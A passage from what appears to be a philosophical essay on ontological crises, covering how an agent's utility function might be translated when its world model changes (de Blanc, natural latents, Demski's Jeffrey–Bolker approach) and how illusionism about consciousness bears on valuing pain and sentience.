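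U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t),

where the sum is over the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for the translation that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back, we should get close to what the new model alone would predict. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should give the same predictions about the agent's sensors. He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and chooses the translation with the smallest total.

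He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of his program was:

| New position | Corresponding old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
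| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about ½ |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If it had valued the old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, it would value the new ones at 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. A more basic limitation is that it can't always distinguish hidden states that produce the same observations. Suppose the occupant's old and new models each have one state in which the device is sentient and one in which it isn't. Neither state ever turns into the other, and both send her the same signals. The correct translation and one that swaps the two states then fit equally well, and the method can't use the states' labels to choose between them, because de Blanc requires it to ignore labels. If the device were sentient with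 probability 0.9, an occupant with the swapped translation would value leaving it cold at 0.1 × (−10) = −1 and heating it at −2, so she would leave it cold, and no observation could reveal her mistake.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, found exact conditions under which a latent variable is guaranteed to carry over from one model to another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Suppose also that once we know either variable, knowing X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if she can work out the value of hers from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

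Temperature meets this condition. If X₁ and X₂ describe two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium, we can learn the temperature from either part, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one part from the other. The condition is necessary because Alice's latent variable has to be a function of Bob's, and Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself.

The device's sentience fails this condition completely. If the device has a 0.3 probability of being sentient, the occupant's uncertainty about its sentience has an entropy of about 0.88 bits both before and after she looks at the wallpaper, whereas the theorem requires an entropy close to zero. This only rules out a guarantee that two people mean the same thing by "pain", and they may still do so if they learnt the word in similar ways.

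Some changes of model make translation impossible. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation as a linear function that turns descriptions in one ontology into the matching descriptions in another. If two situations have the same description in the first ontology but different ones in the second, no such function exists. So if the occupant adopts a theory that gives a suffering device and an unfeeling one the same description, she can't calculate from that description which device suffers.

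### Ontological crises in people

Dai thinks that people face crises like these too. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model that contains everyday objects, people and pets. A prankster replaces that model with one from particle physics. The robot's utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, and the robot crashes when the new model doesn't provide one.

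Dai says our own models resemble the robot's old one. We treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person, though physics has no such labels, and we treat ourselves, other people and mere matter as basic kinds of thing. When we learn physics, we keep our old models and add a few rules for special circumstances instead of translating our values into physical terms.

This usually works well. One reader remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms hadn't made them harder to eat. When someone asked for a serious real-life problem, another reader offered the question of when a fetus, a baby or an animal becomes able to feel pain. Dai expects more trouble in a future with many copied or merged minds, or minds that run on strange materials.

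He also suggests that there may be no acceptable translation. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled way to translate their values, but evolution may have put our models together too haphazardly for one to exist. A reader answered that we have too many translations, since many different utility functions would make the robot go on collecting change in its original house. Both could be right, because there may be many translations and no principled way to choose among them.

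Another reader thought we already have a translation. The world produces our picture of it, and that picture produces our judgements, so we can join the two steps into a single process from world to judgement. But a forged letter about the well also leads to a favourable judgement. The joined process gives us what the agent will think it has achieved, which is what JGWeissman's badly designed agent maximises. To correct for deception and error, we would have to know what the picture was supposed to represent, which is the pointers problem again.

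### Utility without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) traces part of the trouble to the assumption that utility must be a function of complete physical worlds. If the universe consists of quarks and someone values consciousness, her utility function would have to include a way of detecting consciousness from a list of quarks. Demski prefers Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied axioms.

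In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent gives probabilities and utilities to propositions it can think about, and a proposition about a table has the same standing as one about a quark. There need not be any complete descriptions of worlds, since it may always be possible to add more detail. The utilities must average correctly, however. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

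The occupant can apply this rule without knowing any physics. She gives "I leave it cold and it suffers" a utility of −10 and "I leave it cold and it doesn't suffer" a utility of 0. "I leave it cold" then averages −3, as before, so she still heats the device.

Suppose she later decides that the suffering is equally likely to be sharp or dull. She can split the first proposition in two and value sharp suffering at −14 and dull suffering at −6, which still average −10. She doesn't have to keep splitting propositions until she has specified the position of every atom.

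The framework also lets an agent value facts that no finite amount of evidence could establish. Demski's example is a button that is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. A program that calculated this utility by reading through a history one day at a time would never finish if the agent never pressed the button. But the agent only needs a probability that it will press the button at some point. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. After three days without pressing it, the probability that it ever will has fallen to 1/9. Waiting is then worth 10/9 − 80/9, or about −7.8, while pressing the button now is worth 10.

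Demski favours a looser approach based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. It requires only that nobody can easily exploit the agent's expectations by offering it bets. He points out that if waiting has some real benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button for ever while always believing that it will eventually press it. The agent would then never get what it wanted, even though its beliefs were coherent.

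One reviewer of Demski's essay thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework gives at best a hint of how to handle changing ontologies. A full solution would also need to specify the language of the propositions and how the agent should revise its utilities for them as it learns. This seems right. The averaging rule lets the widow value "the ghost is content", but it would also let someone value "the number seven is content". Both people can have coherent preferences at a given time, even though nothing in the world may correspond to what they want.

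### Whether experience is safer

One might argue that an agent should value something that certainly exists, and that experience is the obvious candidate. I could be mistaken about whether ghosts, wells or other people exist, but surely not about whether I am in pain.

Illusionists think we are mistaken even about this, at least as many philosophers describe it. Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, defines illusionism as the view that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist and only seems to. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality that experiences supposedly have, or "what it is like" to have them. On this view, when I jam my finger in a door, I enter a state that I want to end, and introspection wrongly represents it as having a felt quality. Kammerer acknowledges that this is a minority view, but it has attracted more interest recently because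 it offers physicalists a simple way to deal with consciousness.

If illusionists are right, an agent that values only phenomenal experience is in the widow's position. In the formula U(w) = v(e(w)), the stream of experiences e(w) is empty for every history w, so the agent must be indifferent between all its options. It still satisfies all four axioms, because its preferences can't conflict if it has no preference for any option over another.

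Being unsure about illusionism makes surprisingly little difference to this agent. Let i be the probability it gives to illusionism, and d the difference in expected utility between two options if phenomenal experience is real. The overall difference is

(1 − i) · d,

which favours the same option as d unless i is 1. The agent will go on avoiding pain just in case. But i matters to someone who also values other things. Suppose that avoiding a headache is worth 10 units to her if phenomenal pain is real and nothing if it isn't, while finishing a letter to a friend is worth 6 either way. If she can't do both, she should avoid the headache if i is below 0.4 and finish the letter if i is above it.

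Kammerer asks what is good or bad, not what an agent can coherently want, but he finds a similar range of options:

| What has value in itself | What follows if illusionism is true |
|---|---|
| Only phenomenal states | Nothing is good or bad |
| Phenomenal states and some other things | Pain is probably less bad than we thought |
| Only other things | Pain may be as bad as we thought, but for a different reason |

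Kammerer uses a case that resembles erased pain to support the idea that phenomenal pain would be bad in itself. Every night, a man called Piotr wakes up in excruciating pain and can't move or speak for an hour. By morning he has forgotten it completely, and it has no effect on him. Kammerer thinks even an illusionist can agree that this would be bad, just as someone who doesn't believe in dragons can agree that they would be frightening.

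Piotr has a zombie twin, who feels no phenomenal pain. If phenomenal pain makes Piotr's nights worse, then the twin's nights are presumably less bad, and illusionists think all of us are like the twin. Kammerer says it would be an "amazing coincidence" if other features of our pains always made them exactly as bad as phenomenal pain would.

Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, replies that illusionists don't deny that people suffer. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures, and biologists gave up the idea of a vital force without denying that organisms were alive. If someone punches Frankish on the nose, he enters a state that he has learnt to call pain, and he and his opponents disagree only about the nature of that state.

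When Frankish imagines Piotr's nights, he recalls the worst pain he has felt and then adds the thought that it has an irreducibly private quality. Removing that thought doesn't make the pain less awful. He also tries to imagine the private quality alone, in a man who isn't tense or distressed, doesn't want relief and doesn't believe he is in pain. Frankish has no intuition that this would be worse than having all those reactions without the private quality. He thinks pain is bad because it seizes our attention, disturbs our thoughts and makes us desperate for it to stop.

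The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that illusionists who say that consciousness exists have changed the meaning of the word. Frankish answers that we should settle what we are talking about by pointing to examples, not by stipulating a definition. This is a good defence of caring about pain, but an agent with world-based values can use it too. She can use "tree" or "well" to mean whatever is really there in the familiar cases, even if she has described it badly. An agent that values only its own experiences may have more to explain, because "own" and "experience" both depend on categories that Dai thinks physics doesn't contain.

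Pointing to examples works less well for cases unlike the familiar ones. *No Ghost in the Machine* compares our grasp of conscious experience with how people understood temperature in the 1600s. The concept of temperature survived later changes in physics well, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem suggests this is because temperature can be measured from any part of a gas in equilibrium. A person's pain also shows in several ways, such as in her face, her words and her brain activity. But we can't assume that these signs mean the same thing in a duplicate built from an unfamiliar material, and the device behind the wallpaper shows no signs.

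Some philosophers doubt that experience deserves its special place in ethics, even if it exists. Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics Without Sentience*, argues that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness probably has no particular ethical significance. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, defends its significance against Kammerer's argument from the unreliability of introspection. He also responds to a separate argument that sentience can't matter in the way we think because there is sometimes no fact about whether a creature has it. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, argues that the problem remains.

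If there is sometimes no such fact, this would change how you should assess the offer to replace you with a duplicate whose back doesn't ache. You were comparing your present life, worth 100 units, with 110s, where s was the probability that the duplicate was sentient. If the duplicate is a borderline case, there is no such probability, so you would have to decide how much a borderline life counts, and no discovery about the duplicate could show that you had chosen the wrong figure. You should accept if it counts for 0.95 of an ordinary life, which makes it worth 104.5 units, but refuse if it counts for 0.85, which makes it worth 93.5.

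An agent that values percepts avoids these questions. But de Blanc assumes the agent keeps the same sensors, and he leaves open what it should do when someone replaces them. Suppose an agent values high readings from a thermometer, and its owner replaces the thermometer with a camera. The agent must decide which images, if any, count as high readings, so even a utility function defined on percepts may need to be translated.
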